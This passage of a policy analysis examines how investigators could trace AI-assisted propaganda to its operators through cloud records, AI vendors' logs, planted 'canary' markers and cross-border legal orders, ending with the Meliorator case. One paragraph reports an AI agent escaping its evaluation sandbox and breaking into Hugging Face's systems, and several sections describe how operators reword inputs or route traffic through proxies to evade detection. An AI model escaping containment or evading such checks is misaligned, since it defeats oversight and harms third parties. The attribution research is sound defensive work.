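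Traffic records can help identify an operator even if he takes precautions. Suppose Pavel posts through a virtual private network (VPN), a service that replaces his server's address with its own. The social network records only the VPN's address, but the cloud provider may have a record of his server sending a little data to the VPN each time a fake account posts. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 of the provider's servers use the same VPN, and each has a 1 percent chance of sending it something in any given second. About one innocent server would then match two posts by coincidence. With five posts, the chance that any innocent server matches them all falls to about one in a million. However, a server that sends data to the VPN all day would match every post. The provider would also have to keep detailed traffic records and search those of 10,000 customers to find one, and that much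 surveillance may be hard to justify for some fake posts.

The provider also has the server's disk, though it doesn't normally look at what is on it. A copy could be the best evidence, since it might contain the model, the instructions for each fake persona and the program that posted the articles. But the customer may have encrypted the disk, and Heim and colleagues note that many providers offer encrypted storage themselves. Once the customer stops renting, the provider will usually erase the space for the next customer.

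### An early list of tools

*Deployment Corrections* was an early attempt to describe what compute providers could do after an incident. Its first appendix, which draws heavily on unpublished work by Lennart Heim, lists six tools. Providers could report how much AI computing each customer uses, and identify or report those who rent more than a set amount. They could keep a "phone line" open to law enforcement, and ask customers to register or license models they run at large scale. After an incident, they could help with attribution or shut the model down.

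The appendix covers attribution mainly by listing questions investigators would want answered, starting with who rented the computing and who developed the underlying model. They might also need to know whether someone had stolen that model or adapted it from another, and who was liable. The appendix suggests that watermarks or signatures on a model's output could help, and that cases which are hard to trace might require more intrusive methods. It doesn't specify those methods, which is a rather large omission because a provider's existing records aren't enough in the hard cases.

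Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the appendix covers inference. Its case for identifying deployers through compute providers is that most large deployments run in cloud data centers, because big models need a lot of memory and renting computing power is usually cheapest.

But this argument is strongest for large deployments. The appendix's example of a customer worth checking is a new user who rents more than 1,000 chips for three months. That is about 2.2 million chip-hours, more than a million times what the 8,913 articles required. Registration would also apply only to large-scale inference, and the appendix concedes that it might be hard to verify and enforce. The phone line is probably the most relevant of the six tools to a small campaign, provided the police know which company to call.

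### Prompts, outputs and bare servers

A model developer may hold evidence that a cloud provider lacks. When someone uses ChatGPT, OpenAI's servers receive the prompt and send the answer, so OpenAI can store both with the user's account. A cloud provider that rents out a bare server normally sees neither prompts nor answers, because the customer's own software handles them.

Prompts can reveal a great deal, even about work the user did elsewhere. Tibetan Review's *Official's ChatGPT use accidentally revealed China's industry-scale transnational repression operation* (2026) relays a CNN story about a Chinese law enforcement official who used ChatGPT like a diary. The official described efforts to intimidate dissidents abroad, including a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for a dissident who was still alive. OpenAI's investigators matched the notes to real online activity, although other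 tools had produced much of the operation's content. If the official had rented a server and kept the diary with an open-weight model, the cloud provider would have had only billing records and some encrypted traffic.

The records available depend on who runs the model, regardless of who built it. Companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI sell access to open-weight models, and Chocron and colleagues put them in the same category as OpenAI and Anthropic because they receive prompts and can link each one to an account. An operator who uses such a company to avoid the developer may still have their prompts logged by that company.

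The log also covers only the customer's use of the service. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), an article on the website anoni.net, describes a surveillance system that somebody built with Claude's help but ran entirely on a local model. According to the article, Anthropic banned the account but could not disable the system. Anthropic's records might show how the system was designed, but they would not show whom it watched afterwards.

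### Guessing at the work from outside

Since a cloud provider doesn't read its customers' data, researchers have asked how much it could work out about their computing jobs from how the chips behave. Identifying jobs this way is called workload classification. Training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and the chips constantly exchange results. Inference for a popular chatbot rises and falls as people wake up and go to bed. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that providers could probably recognize both kinds of large job from information they mostly had already. They didn't think a provider could check more detailed properties, such as what data a customer trained on, without seeing the customer's code or data.

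They also listed evasion as an unsolved problem, since a customer could add pointless calculations or run jobs together to make one kind of work look like another. Evasion hardly matters for a small propaganda campaign, because a job that takes one chip two hours gives the provider very little to classify.

Confidential computing further limits what the provider can see. Ordinary encryption protects data stored on a disk or crossing a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and someone with enough access to the machine could copy it at that point. Confidential computing hardware protects the data while the program runs and keeps the keys from the provider, so the provider's administrators can't read it. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it has loaded, so the customer can check the machine before sending it any data.

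Confidential computing keeps a server's memory encrypted while it is in use. Hospitals, banks and propagandists all have good reasons to want this. Investigators who asked the provider for a copy of the memory would get scrambled data. They could still learn who rented the server, for how long and which addresses it contacted, but they would have less evidence of what the customer did with it.

Heim and colleagues thought the same technology might also help regulators. With more research, customers might use it to prove one fact about their work, such as that they had kept a certain kind of data out of a model's training, without revealing the rest. A company that wants a license might agree to this, but a propagandist would not volunteer. If a government required such proof from anyone renting a server, it would have to decide which programs all other customers could run.

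### Evidence in two places

When an AI agent causes harm, the victim and the company that runs the model each have only part of the evidence, according to *Who Owns This Agent?* by Chocron and colleagues. The victim sees the agent's messages and network traffic, but these don't identify the company or the account. The company has detailed logs for each account, but it sees only what goes into and out of the model, and it can't tell from a complaint about a fake profile which of its many simultaneous sessions to examine.

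In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent it was evaluating had escaped from its sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and began to reconstruct what the agent had done. OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its evaluation. Nobody knew who was responsible until the two investigations connected, because Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the traffic and ask it to intervene.

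A cloud customer register might have shortened this if the attack came from rented servers, but only because OpenAI, like Anthropic in the case of the false homicide tip, had no reason to hide its name. The case is therefore a poor test of identity checks, but it shows how two competent companies can each have only part of the answer.

Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can already solve individual cases by combining records from platforms, networks and banks. They doubt that this will work when agents cause incidents faster than people can investigate them. Their solution is to plant a marker, which they call a canary, in something the agent will read, and then ask the vendor which account read it. It works in four steps:

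1. An authorized party, such as the police or a social network's abuse team, works out what the agent reads and plants the canary there. If the agent answers messages, they can send it one that mentions an invented reference number, such as RMA-7T4Q19. If it doesn't, they have to guess where it will go next and leave the canary there, with a trigger that records when the agent reads it.
2. They send the canary and a short time window to every participating vendor, since they don't know which one the agent uses.
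3. Each vendor searches the inputs of the sessions that were active in that window. The investigators don't see any other customer's prompts.
4. The vendor ranks the matching sessions. It can warn or suspend the account holder itself, or pass the result to the investigators for further inquiry or legal process.

The method works only if the vendor keeps logs that connect each input to an account, searches them honestly and keeps the request secret from the operator. Investigators must also be able to send text that the agent will read, and the agent must use somebody else's service, since otherwise there is no vendor log to search. Even then, the method identifies only an account, which may be under a false name.

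### How well the markers worked

A reference number is easy to find if it reaches the log intact. In the tests without an adversary, a search recovered every code the researchers put into a conversation and every random identifier they put into a server's responses. But an operator can have a second program rewrite everything before the vendor's model sees it, and that program will destroy the marker if it rewords the message or removes the number.

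The researchers therefore also tried "semantic" canaries, which are properties of the text that survive rewording, such as an angry tone or a particular topic. Many innocent people write angrily, so one property isn't enough. For conversations, the researchers drew up 30 properties and secretly chose five at random, which gives 142,506 possible combinations. The vendor then used software to check each session for those five properties and counted it as a match if at least three were present.

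The tests covered synthetic conversations, web pages, and an agent that tried to break into 15 purpose-built websites. A match in the last two tests required four of the five properties.

| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
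| Hacking agent | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The figures in the first column are probably a little too high for web pages and the hacking agent, since the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the software more to work with. The false matches in the last column are a bigger problem. If 10,000 conversations were active in the time window, a rate of 1.5 percent would flag 150 unrelated ones, probably along with the one being sought. A stricter setting for conversations, with nine planted properties and six needed for a match, wrongly matched only 0.2 percent, or 20 of the 10,000, but found just 79 percent of the marked ones.

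The result is therefore a list of suspects, as Chocron and colleagues acknowledge. The investigators could shorten the list by sending the agent a second message with five new properties. If the errors were independent, only about two of the 10,000 innocent conversations would match both times. But the errors may not be independent, because some people may write in a way that keeps setting off the detector.

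Targeted rewriting reduced detection the most, cutting the share of marked conversations that the vendor found from 96.4 to 19.2 percent in the test. In this attack, the operator knows all 30 properties but not which five the investigators chose, and uses a program to replace any it finds. In theory, however, this should be hard to do reliably. An operator who removed 15 of the 30 from everything the agent read would escape half the time, and would have to remove 28 to be certain of escaping.

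The researchers argue that evasion makes the agent worse at its job. In a separate test with nine planted properties, targeted rewriting left 84.7 percent of the marked conversations detectable, more than doubled the length of messages and lost over a quarter of the names and numbers in them. An operator could also defeat the stricter search by having the agent ignore any message with six or more of the 30 properties, but the agent would then ignore 84 percent of ordinary messages too.

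That would ruin a romance scam, which depends on answering its victims. It would matter much less to a propagandist whose fake accounts mostly post and rarely read. An agent that argues with strangers about an election has to read their replies, so a social network could plant canaries in the thread. But if Pavel has a model write 8,913 articles from his own instructions, the model reads nothing in which an investigator could have planted a canary. An investigator could plant one only if Pavel gave the model news stories to rewrite and someone guessed which ones.

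### How long the evidence lasts

A canary search needs only recent logs, because investigators choose when the agent reads the marker. Once the campaign is over, no agent is left to read a marker, so investigators depend on whatever records the provider happened to keep.

Cloud providers don't seem to keep records for any standard period. Heim and colleagues write that providers keep them for as long as regulations or their own business require, and they propose legislation to make providers keep the relevant ones. They argue that developers who break the law may not keep adequate records themselves. Their proposal would let regulators see general figures on computing use on request, but keep the details confidential unless enforcement or a court case requires them.

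Suppose a campaign runs for 300 days before anyone notices, and investigators need another 30 days to find the provider and ask it to stop deleting logs. If the provider keeps traffic logs for 90 days, only those from the last 60 days of the campaign survive, a fifth of the total. If it keeps them for 30 days, none of the campaign's logs survive. The oldest entries disappear first, and these may be the most valuable, since an operator is more likely to have logged in from home while still setting things up. The Commerce Department's proposed two-year rule for identity records would preserve the login addresses, but not the rest of the traffic or any prompts.

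Delays this long are realistic. Philadelphia police learned of Claude's false tip after 81 days, and South Korea's intelligence service posted political comments for more than three years before an informant exposed it. In the ChatGPT diary case, rumors of the dissident's death spread online in 2023, but OpenAI didn't publish its report on the operation until February 2026.

Some customers of AI companies arrange for "zero data retention", under which the company that runs the model does not store prompts and outputs after processing them, with exceptions that vary between companies. Businesses often want this to protect trade secrets or their own customers' privacy. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) describes a memorandum of 3 December 2026 in which the US Justice Department tells prosecutors to ask whether choosing zero data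 retention was reasonable given the risks, and whether the business kept other evidence. The memorandum creates no new legal duties. It gives a business that expects to defend its conduct to prosecutors a reason to keep logs, but a propagandist has no such reason.

Courts can also stop a company from deleting records. According to Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026), a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI objected that this meant keeping billions of conversations, but a second judge upheld the order. The order applied only going forward, so it could not recover logs that OpenAI had already deleted. It was also very broad, since nearly all of the conversations belonged to people who had nothing to do with the case.

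In October 2026, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital attacks on activists and journalists, urged AI companies to help stop governments from using their products against critics abroad (*How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, 2026). According to the Chinese version of the anoni.net article, *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), they want companies to keep detailed records of each incident, including data that could help attribute it, because some digital campaigns against exiles have ended in physical harm and then in lawsuits or criminal investigations. The researchers acknowledge that what a company should keep depends on local law and remains contested. By 8 November, anoni.net had found no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI.

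Keeping records only of incidents would affect far fewer people than keeping everyone's prompts, and it would preserve evidence that a company would otherwise delete on its usual schedule after banning an account. It would not help with operations that the company never noticed. The records would also contain whatever an operation had collected about its targets, such as where they live and whom they talk to, so a company that kept the records for a future trial would have to protect those people from a leak.

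## How authorities obtain the records, at home and abroad

Suppose an FBI agent has traced one of Pavel's fake posts to a server and knows which American cloud provider owns the server's internet address. The provider could look up the customer in minutes, but it generally isn't allowed to give the agent the name just because the agent asks, and the agent can't compel it to without a legal ground, usually a suspected crime. Even then, the agent would get the name of Pavel's reseller, a European company, and would have to start again under another country's law.

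### What each American order yields

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 controls what the US government can get from companies that store or process other people's communications. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022) includes cloud computing providers among these companies. One section of the Act, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* in the U.S. Code, gives investigators three main ways to compel disclosure.

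| Tool | What the government needs | What it can get |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A grand jury, a trial, or a statute that lets the agency issue one | Name, address, card or bank account number, session times, assigned network addresses, start date and type of service |
| Court order | Specific facts showing that the records are probably relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation | The same, plus other records about the customer, such as traffic logs |
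| Warrant | Probable cause to believe that the search will find evidence of a crime | All of this, plus the contents of what the customer stored |

A subpoena doesn't usually need a judge's approval in advance, and it covers most of what a provider asks for at sign-up, but it doesn't clearly cover everything a KYC rule would add. The statute's list includes the customer's name but not the beneficial owners' names or a copy of a passport, so the agent would presumably need a court order for those. In Pavel's case, a subpoena to whoever held the file would produce Larch Digital's name and the card used to pay, and a court order would produce the name of Larch Digital's declared owner.

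The agent would also need a court order for traffic logs, and finding Pavel behind a VPN could mean searching the logs of 10,000 customers. The provider could ask the court to cancel or narrow an order for an unusually large amount of data. A customer might also object under the Constitution. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the police needed a warrant for a suspect's mobile phone location history, although the Act had let them get it with a court order. The constitutional argument may be weaker for a server's logs, because people have less reason to regard them as private than a record of everywhere they have been.

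The government could sometimes obtain the contents of the server's disk under the Act with a subpoena or court order, but it would have to notify the customer. It can ask to delay the notice, but Pavel could erase the server the day he received it. The government doesn't have to notify him if it gets a warrant, and at least one federal appeals court has ruled that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of emails even where the Act does not.

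Without involving a judge, the government can tell the provider to preserve the records it has for 90 days while the agent prepares the paperwork, and it can renew the request for another 90 days.

### What a provider can volunteer

The Act also restricts what providers can disclose voluntarily. Under the U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*, a provider can give the government a customer's details without legal process if the customer consents, if it needs to protect its own rights or property, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. A false claim that polling stations have closed would rarely meet the last condition. The exception for the provider's own property is more useful when a customer has paid with a stolen card.

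These limits on customer records apply only to American government agencies. The Act lets the provider give a customer's name to a social network, a journalist or a foreign police force, though its contract with the customer or another country's privacy law may forbid it. The provider could therefore give German police, on request, a name that the FBI would need a subpoena to get. The provider generally can't give a foreign government the contents of communications, which have stronger protection.

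An archived U.S. Department of Justice manual advises investigators to first work out whether the Act covers a company. Congress wrote the Act long before chatbots existed, so its coverage is probably less certain for a developer that stores prompts than for a company that rents out servers.

### Finding a crime

Pavel may not have committed a crime, which is the harder problem for the agent. The First Amendment protects most false political statements, and no general federal law makes it a crime to spread disinformation. A court order under the Act requires a criminal investigation, and a grand jury needs a possible crime to investigate, so the agent has to find something else Pavel did that might be a crime.

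He may have committed a crime in running the campaign. Using other people's identity documents to open accounts is identity theft, paying with stolen cards is fraud, and taking over a design firm's server is hacking. If he worked for a sanctioned organization, paying an American company for services could break sanctions law. The Justice Department relied on sanctions and money-laundering law in 2024 when it obtained warrants against the Russian fake-account program Meliorator.

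Lying about how to vote comes closer to being a crime in itself, but prosecutors have struggled with these cases too. In 2016 Douglass Mackey posted images with the false message that Hillary Clinton's supporters could vote by text. A jury convicted him in 2023 of conspiring to deprive people of their right to vote. In July 2025 an appeals court overturned the conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy.

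The offense that best fits a foreign influence operation is acting for a foreign government or political party without registering as its agent. In a memorandum of 5 February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the foreign-agent laws only for conduct similar to traditional espionage. A public relations agency that posed as 300 invented voters for a foreign ministry would probably not meet that standard.

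An identity requirement might help investigators partly by giving dishonest customers more opportunities to break the law. An operator who signs up with a stolen passport leaves a false record, but the crime lets investigators demand the rest of the file. They may have no such power to demand the accurate records of an operator who signs up truthfully and posts lawful falsehoods.

Britain has fewer of these difficulties. Its National Security Act 2023 created an offense of foreign interference, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. The offense covers misrepresentation, including true information presented in a misleading way, that is made on behalf of a foreign power and meant to interfere with how people take part in politics. British investigators could open a case on the fake voters themselves if they had reason to suspect a foreign power, but they might need the customer's name to find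 out whether one was involved. A purely domestic campaign would fall outside the offense.

The European Union has no common offense of disinformation, and its members' laws differ. France imposes a fine for false news that disturbs the public peace and up to a year in prison for false news that diverts votes. The maximum sentence for an offense affects which records a French investigator can get from a provider elsewhere in the EU.

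### Requests that cross a border

The traditional way to get records from abroad is mutual legal assistance. The investigator's government sends a request to the other country's government, which checks it and orders the company to comply under that country's law. The European Commission's *E-evidence* puts the average wait at ten months. Governments have therefore been trying to let investigators seek records directly from the company.

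| Route | Who receives the request | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | The other government | 10 months on average |
| European Investigation Order | Authorities in another EU country | Up to 120 days |
| European Production Order | The provider or its representative in the EU | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency |
| Second Additional Protocol | The provider | 30 days before the investigator can seek enforcement |

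The American CLOUD Act of 2018 made clear that a provider under US jurisdiction must hand over data it controls even if the server is abroad, so an American agent can use a warrant to obtain data that Amazon stores in Frankfurt. The act also authorized agreements that let a foreign government request data, including the contents of communications, directly from American companies in cases of serious crime. According to *The U.K.-U.S. Data Access Agreement* (Deedman and Propp, 2025), only Britain and Australia had such agreements by June 2025.

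Britain made 20,104 requests in the agreement's first two years. Less than 1 percent of them used the procedure for obtaining trial evidence. Nearly all the rest used interception warrants, and British prosecutors can't normally present intercepted material in court, so the agreement has so far been much better suited to identifying suspects than to convicting them.

The agreement also has gaps that matter for tracing propaganda. British authorities can't use it to target Americans or anyone located in the United States, so they couldn't use it to pursue the student in Texas who rented a server for a stranger. It removes legal barriers but doesn't compel companies to answer, and some British providers have been reluctant to comply with American requests because they feared breaking data-protection law.

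In Canada, the Balsillie School of International Affairs (BSIA, 2026) wants the government to suspend talks on a similar agreement. It argues that the British figures show mass surveillance, since the requests were overwhelmingly for interception rather than stored data. This misreads the figures somewhat. Deedman and Propp explain that a British interception warrant also covers stored messages, which are all some companies can provide. BSIA's stronger objection is that American authorities could obtain Canadians' data under standards that would be unconstitutional in Canada.

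### Ten days in Europe

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which took effect on 18 August 2026, lets a prosecutor or judge in one member country order a provider based or represented in another to produce records. Judge-Raza (2026), in *EU e-Evidence*, calls it a major change in how European authorities obtain evidence across borders. The regulation covers hosting companies, domain registries and social networks that serve the EU, wherever they keep the data. Member countries must be able to fine a company up to 2 percent of its worldwide turnover for not complying.

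eucrim's *E-evidence Regulation and Directive Published* explains that the data investigators can request depends on the offense. For any crime, they can demand a customer's identity details and, solely to identify the user, IP addresses with exact times. They can demand other traffic data and content only if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least three years, with exceptions for offenses such as hacking and child abuse. A French prosecutor with only a false-news case could therefore get Larch Digital's name from a host in Ireland, but not the traffic logs that might reveal Pavel behind a VPN.

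The provider's country also has less chance to object to a request for a name. If investigators want traffic data or contents and the suspect or the crime is outside their country, they must notify the authorities where the provider is based. Those authorities can refuse on grounds that include press freedom, or in many cases because the conduct isn't a crime in their country. They aren't notified of requests for identity details. This helps investigators trace a propagandist quickly, but a government that prosecutes its critics could use the same procedure to learn who runs an anonymous website. Civil-society groups, journalists and internet companies asked the European Parliament to reject the package in June 2023, partly because they considered its notification system ineffective.

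In March 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings against 22 member countries for not fully adopting the companion law, which requires companies to appoint someone to receive the orders, according to DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026). Ireland, where most big American technology companies have their European headquarters, passed its law only on 15 July. By then, there was therefore too little experience with the ten-day legal deadline to know how long companies would take in practice.

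Foreign orders to American companies can also conflict with American law. If a German court orders Microsoft to produce a customer's files, the Stored Communications Act may forbid Microsoft to comply. Microsoft can object within ten days. If the German authority insists, a court must weigh both countries' interests, and the order is suspended until the court decides. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, reports that most participants in a workshop it drew on expected little from this procedure. They wanted an EU-US agreement, but the talks had stalled. Microsoft, which would benefit from such an agreement, helped fund DFRLab's paper and took part in the workshops, but the legal conflict is real. It mainly affects orders for the contents of files, and a customer's name should be easier to obtain.

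### Treaties still waiting for signatures

Outside the EU, the Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, would let investigators order subscriber information directly from a company in another member country once five countries have ratified it. Costa Rica became the fourth on 15 April 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Costa Rica becomes the fourth state to ratify the Second Additional Protocol* (2026). *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*, an entry in the Dutch government treaty database Verdragenbank, shows that Hungary and Costa Rica have limited this power. Both require a prosecutor, judge or other independent authority to supervise each order, and ask for a copy of any order sent to a company on their territory.

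A newer United Nations treaty on cybercrime is further from taking effect. It had 3 of the 40 ratifications it needs when the free-speech group FIRE reviewed it in *Countries are hiding censorship in ‘cybercrime’ bills*. The treaty provides for sharing data about people accused of any crime that carries at least four years in prison, and in many countries those crimes include criticizing the government.

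China has since proposed a supplement to the UN Cybercrime Convention that would make it a crime to deliberately spread false information with AI (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). Companies that supplied technical support could be liable if they should have known about the crime. The proposal would give investigators the offense they need, but it would also let each government decide which information was false and then ask other countries to identify whoever published it.

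### Resellers and hosts that don't answer

Each reseller adds another request. If Pavel's reseller is in the EU, a German prosecutor might get the reseller's name from the American provider in ten days and Larch's name from the reseller in another ten. If the reseller is in a country that accepts only mutual legal assistance requests, the second step takes ten months on average. Three such resellers in a row would take 30 months, but the Commerce Department's proposed rule would have required them to keep the customer's file for only two years after the account closed. The prosecutor can't send the requests all at once, because each reseller's answer identifies the next one.

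Some hosts, known as "bulletproof" hosts, ignore complaints and police requests and advertise this to attract customers, so a duty to identify customers would have little effect on them. They often rent out the same machines through companies in several countries.

Governments have tried sanctions, which freeze a host's assets and forbid other companies to deal with it. In May 2025 the EU sanctioned Stark Industries, a host registered in Britain, and the two brothers who ran it, for enabling Russian cyberattacks and disinformation. Within weeks, much of Stark's network was operating under other company names. The US Treasury sanctioned the Russian host Aeza Group in July. In November it sanctioned Hypercore, a British company it said Aeza had used to move its internet addresses after the July sanctions.

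Moving costs these hosts money and probably loses them some customers, so the sanctions may have reduced abuse a little. But sanctions don't give investigators the hosts' customer lists. Seizing servers is a more promising way to identify customers, because the disks may contain evidence about them even if the host never asked for their names. In February 2025, the day after the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned a host called Zservers, Dutch police announced that they had seized 127 of its servers in Amsterdam. However, police can only seize servers in countries that cooperate.

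### Countries that already identify server customers

China has gone furthest in requiring identification. Its 2022 law against telecom and online fraud requires companies to verify a customer's real identity before providing cloud services, server hosting, domain registration or services that disguise an internet address. This helps the Chinese police find dissidents as well as ordinary fraudsters. It does little to help a foreign investigator identify a propagandist working for the Chinese state, because that state decides whether to release the record.

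India is a more useful example for judging a rule in a democracy. In April 2022 its computer emergency response team, CERT-In, ordered data centers, cloud providers, companies that rent out virtual servers and consumer VPN services to register their customers. They must record each customer's validated name, address and contact number, the internet addresses assigned to the customer, the purpose of the rental and the customer's ownership structure, and keep these records for five years after the customer leaves. The order covers both domestic and foreign customers and has no threshold of computing power, so it would cover a propagandist who rents little computing power more reliably than the American proposal would. Several large VPN companies responded by removing their servers from India and offering Indian internet addresses from machines abroad. An influence operation could presumably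 rent its servers abroad too.

The EU requires domain name owners to be identified but has no general equivalent for people who rent servers. Its NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, which member countries had to adopt by October 2024, requires registries and the companies that sell domain registrations to collect and verify owners' names and contact details. These organizations must answer justified requests for the data within 72 hours. If a campaign uses fake news websites, a request for domain records may identify someone faster than a request to the cloud provider, though an operator who posts only on social media doesn't need a domain.

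The EU's main cloud proposal of 2026, the Cloud and AI Development Act, addresses who runs the cloud. DFRLab describes four levels of assurance, which range from keeping data in the EU to full European ownership and control of the provider. These levels would not help an investigator identify a provider's customers.

### Who would do the attributing

Even when authorities have a legal way to get the records, they still have to open an investigation, and the United States dismantled much of its specialized capacity to do so in 2025. The Bondi memorandum that restricted foreign-agent charges also disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. In April, the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation, the successor to the Global Engagement Center. In August, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign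 Influence Center, which had coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on influence operations.

The administration argued that such work had become a cover for censoring Americans. Ordinary FBI agents and prosecutors can still investigate campaigns that involve crimes, and intelligence agencies can still collect information about foreign governments. But fewer people are now assigned to notice campaigns and connect them to earlier ones, which usually has to happen before anyone knows which provider to subpoena.

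Sanctions on those responsible have also become less likely. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Reprioritizes Cybersecurity Efforts to Protect America* (2025), an executive order of 6 June 2025 clarifies that cyber sanctions "do not apply to election-related activities". Defense One's *Trump limits use of cyber rules to punish US hackers, election meddlers* reported that the government would no longer use them to deter election meddling.

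The order itself changed much less. Digital Watch's *Trump Executive Order revises US cyber policy and sanctions scope* notes that the line about elections appears in the fact sheet and not in the order. A&O Shearman's *Trump White House issues executive order on cybersecurity* explains that the relevant edit replaced "any person" with "any foreign person". Even this edit may have had no practical effect, since the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) found no case in which the government had used cyber sanctions against a domestic person. A separate 2018 order also allows sanctions for foreign election interference, and the June order did not amend it. The government therefore still appears to have the legal power to sanction a foreign propagandist, but it has announced that it doesn't intend to use its cyber sanctions this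 way.

European governments have kept or expanded their units. France's VIGINUM, founded in 2021, detects foreign digital interference and publishes detailed technical reports on it. Sweden has had a Psychological Defence Agency since 2022. The EU's diplomatic service analyses foreign campaigns and the connections between them. Since October 2024, the EU has also been able to sanction people and companies for Russian information manipulation, and it used this power against Stark Industries.

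These bodies could find the campaign, but they generally couldn't obtain the customer's records themselves. VIGINUM, for example, works from publicly accessible content, and a European Production Order requires criminal proceedings. If VIGINUM traced Pavel's posts to a rented server, it would have to persuade a prosecutor that he had broken a law before anyone could order the provider to name him.

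## How AI-assisted operations have been traced

Investigators have traced several AI-assisted propaganda campaigns to real people or companies without any known help from a cloud provider's identity check. The investigators relied on email accounts, domain registrations, AI companies' logs and, in one case, Russian documents obtained by an intelligence service. These cases are the closest thing to a test of whether a verified cloud customer record would have helped, because they show which records investigators used at each step and who held them.

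### Meliorator and the recovery emails

In July 2024 the Justice Department announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 accounts on X (formerly Twitter). Russian operatives had used an AI-assisted program called Meliorator to create the fictitious people behind the accounts, many of them supposedly American. According to the department, a deputy editor-in-chief of RT, Russia's state-run news organization, led the program's development from early 2022. A year later, an officer of the FSB, a Russian security service, set up a "private intelligence organization" with the Kremlin's approval and money. Its members, who included RT employees, had access to the fake accounts.

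The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), an advisory written with Dutch and Canadian agencies, explains how Meliorator worked. An operator chose a type of persona, and the software filled in a name, a location, political views and a biography. The developers called these personas "souls" and their automated actions, such as posting a video or liking another fake account's post, "thoughts." The software sent each persona's traffic through a proxy, an intermediary machine, in the country where the persona supposedly lived, so an invented American would appear to log in from the United States.

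This obstructed the route on which a cloud customer register depends, because investigators who looked up the internet addresses from which the accounts posted would have found the proxies. The operation's weak point was email. X confirms each new account by sending a code to its email address. The developers bought two domains, which let them create as many addresses as they liked. They received the mail on the same server as the program, which read each code and sent it back to X. They registered 922 accounts through one domain and 46 through the other, according to VOA's *Russia falsely denies ties with AI-operated disinformation bot farm on X*.

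The FBI did not start with the posts. Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They’ve Unraveled A Russian Bot Network*, an account of the FBI's affidavit, reports that another US agency, which the affidavit does not name, tipped off the bureau about RT's project and the FSB officer. Agents then confirmed the tip with several companies' records:

1. X provided the email addresses behind suspicious accounts, many of which used unfamiliar domains.
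2. The company in Arizona that had sold the domains provided the buyer's details. The buyer was an invented resident of Lithuania called Milan Blokhin, who had connected through a Lithuanian VPN.
3. Google provided records of an account associated with the domains. Someone had created it from an address in Russia. VOA adds that the user had also opened his email without the VPN, which revealed that he was in Moscow.
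4. The email account listed a recovery address, which lets a user who has lost a password get back in. The recovery account listed another recovery address, and that third account had a phone number. The number led to one of the two RT employees in the tip.

CyberScoop's *US, international authorities seize Russian AI bot farm* identifies the person behind the domain purchases as Meliorator's lead developer. He had evidently tried to hide his identity when he bought the domains, but the third email account dated from December 2015, more than six years before he began buying equipment for the project. An identity check on new cloud customers would not have produced that clue, which came from an ordinary email account whose connections he had probably forgotten.

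The payments mattered mainly because they gave the government a legal case. The Justice Department argued that the FSB's use of American domains violated the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which was also part of the legal basis for the Commerce Department's proposed customer rule. An FBI agent quoted by Courthouse News argued that the payments broke money-laundering law because the operatives had sent money into the United States to promote an unlawful activity. A court in Arizona ordered the domain seller, Namecheap, to redirect both domains to FBI servers. The operators could then not receive X's codes or use those domains to register new accounts. X voluntarily suspended the remaining accounts.

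A verified cloud customer record might have helped a little. The FBI advisory lists the internet addresses that the domains used and when they used them. The main domain pointed to one address from June 2022 to January 2024, apart from five days, and the second domain used the same address for most of the second half of 2023. In January 2024 both moved to the same new address within three days of each other. Someone was therefore probably renting a machine to the developers for a year and a half, and might have known a good deal about them. The advisory does not name the companies that owned the machines. The Commerce proposal would have required an American provider to verify the customer, though the man who invented the identity of Milan Blokhin might well have supplied false documents too. It would have required nothing of a Russian company unless that company resold American computing.

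Investigators knew that the domain seller had a false name on file. But the Commerce proposal would probably not have applied to the sale, because a company that only sells domain names does not rent out computing. The FBI and its partners instead recommended that social networks improve their checks, and suggested that these checks could resemble know-your-customer rules.

A better customer record would have done even less to identify the sponsor. The published email trail leads to an RT employee, while the claims about the FSB officer and the Kremlin rest on the unnamed agency's tip. RT's press office answered the accusation of running a "bot farm" with a joke, and Russia's state news agency, RIA Novosti, replied that the West never presents any evidence for such accusations. The email trail contradicts this, but outsiders can't check the evidence for the FSB's role.

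### The advertising agency and its unknown client

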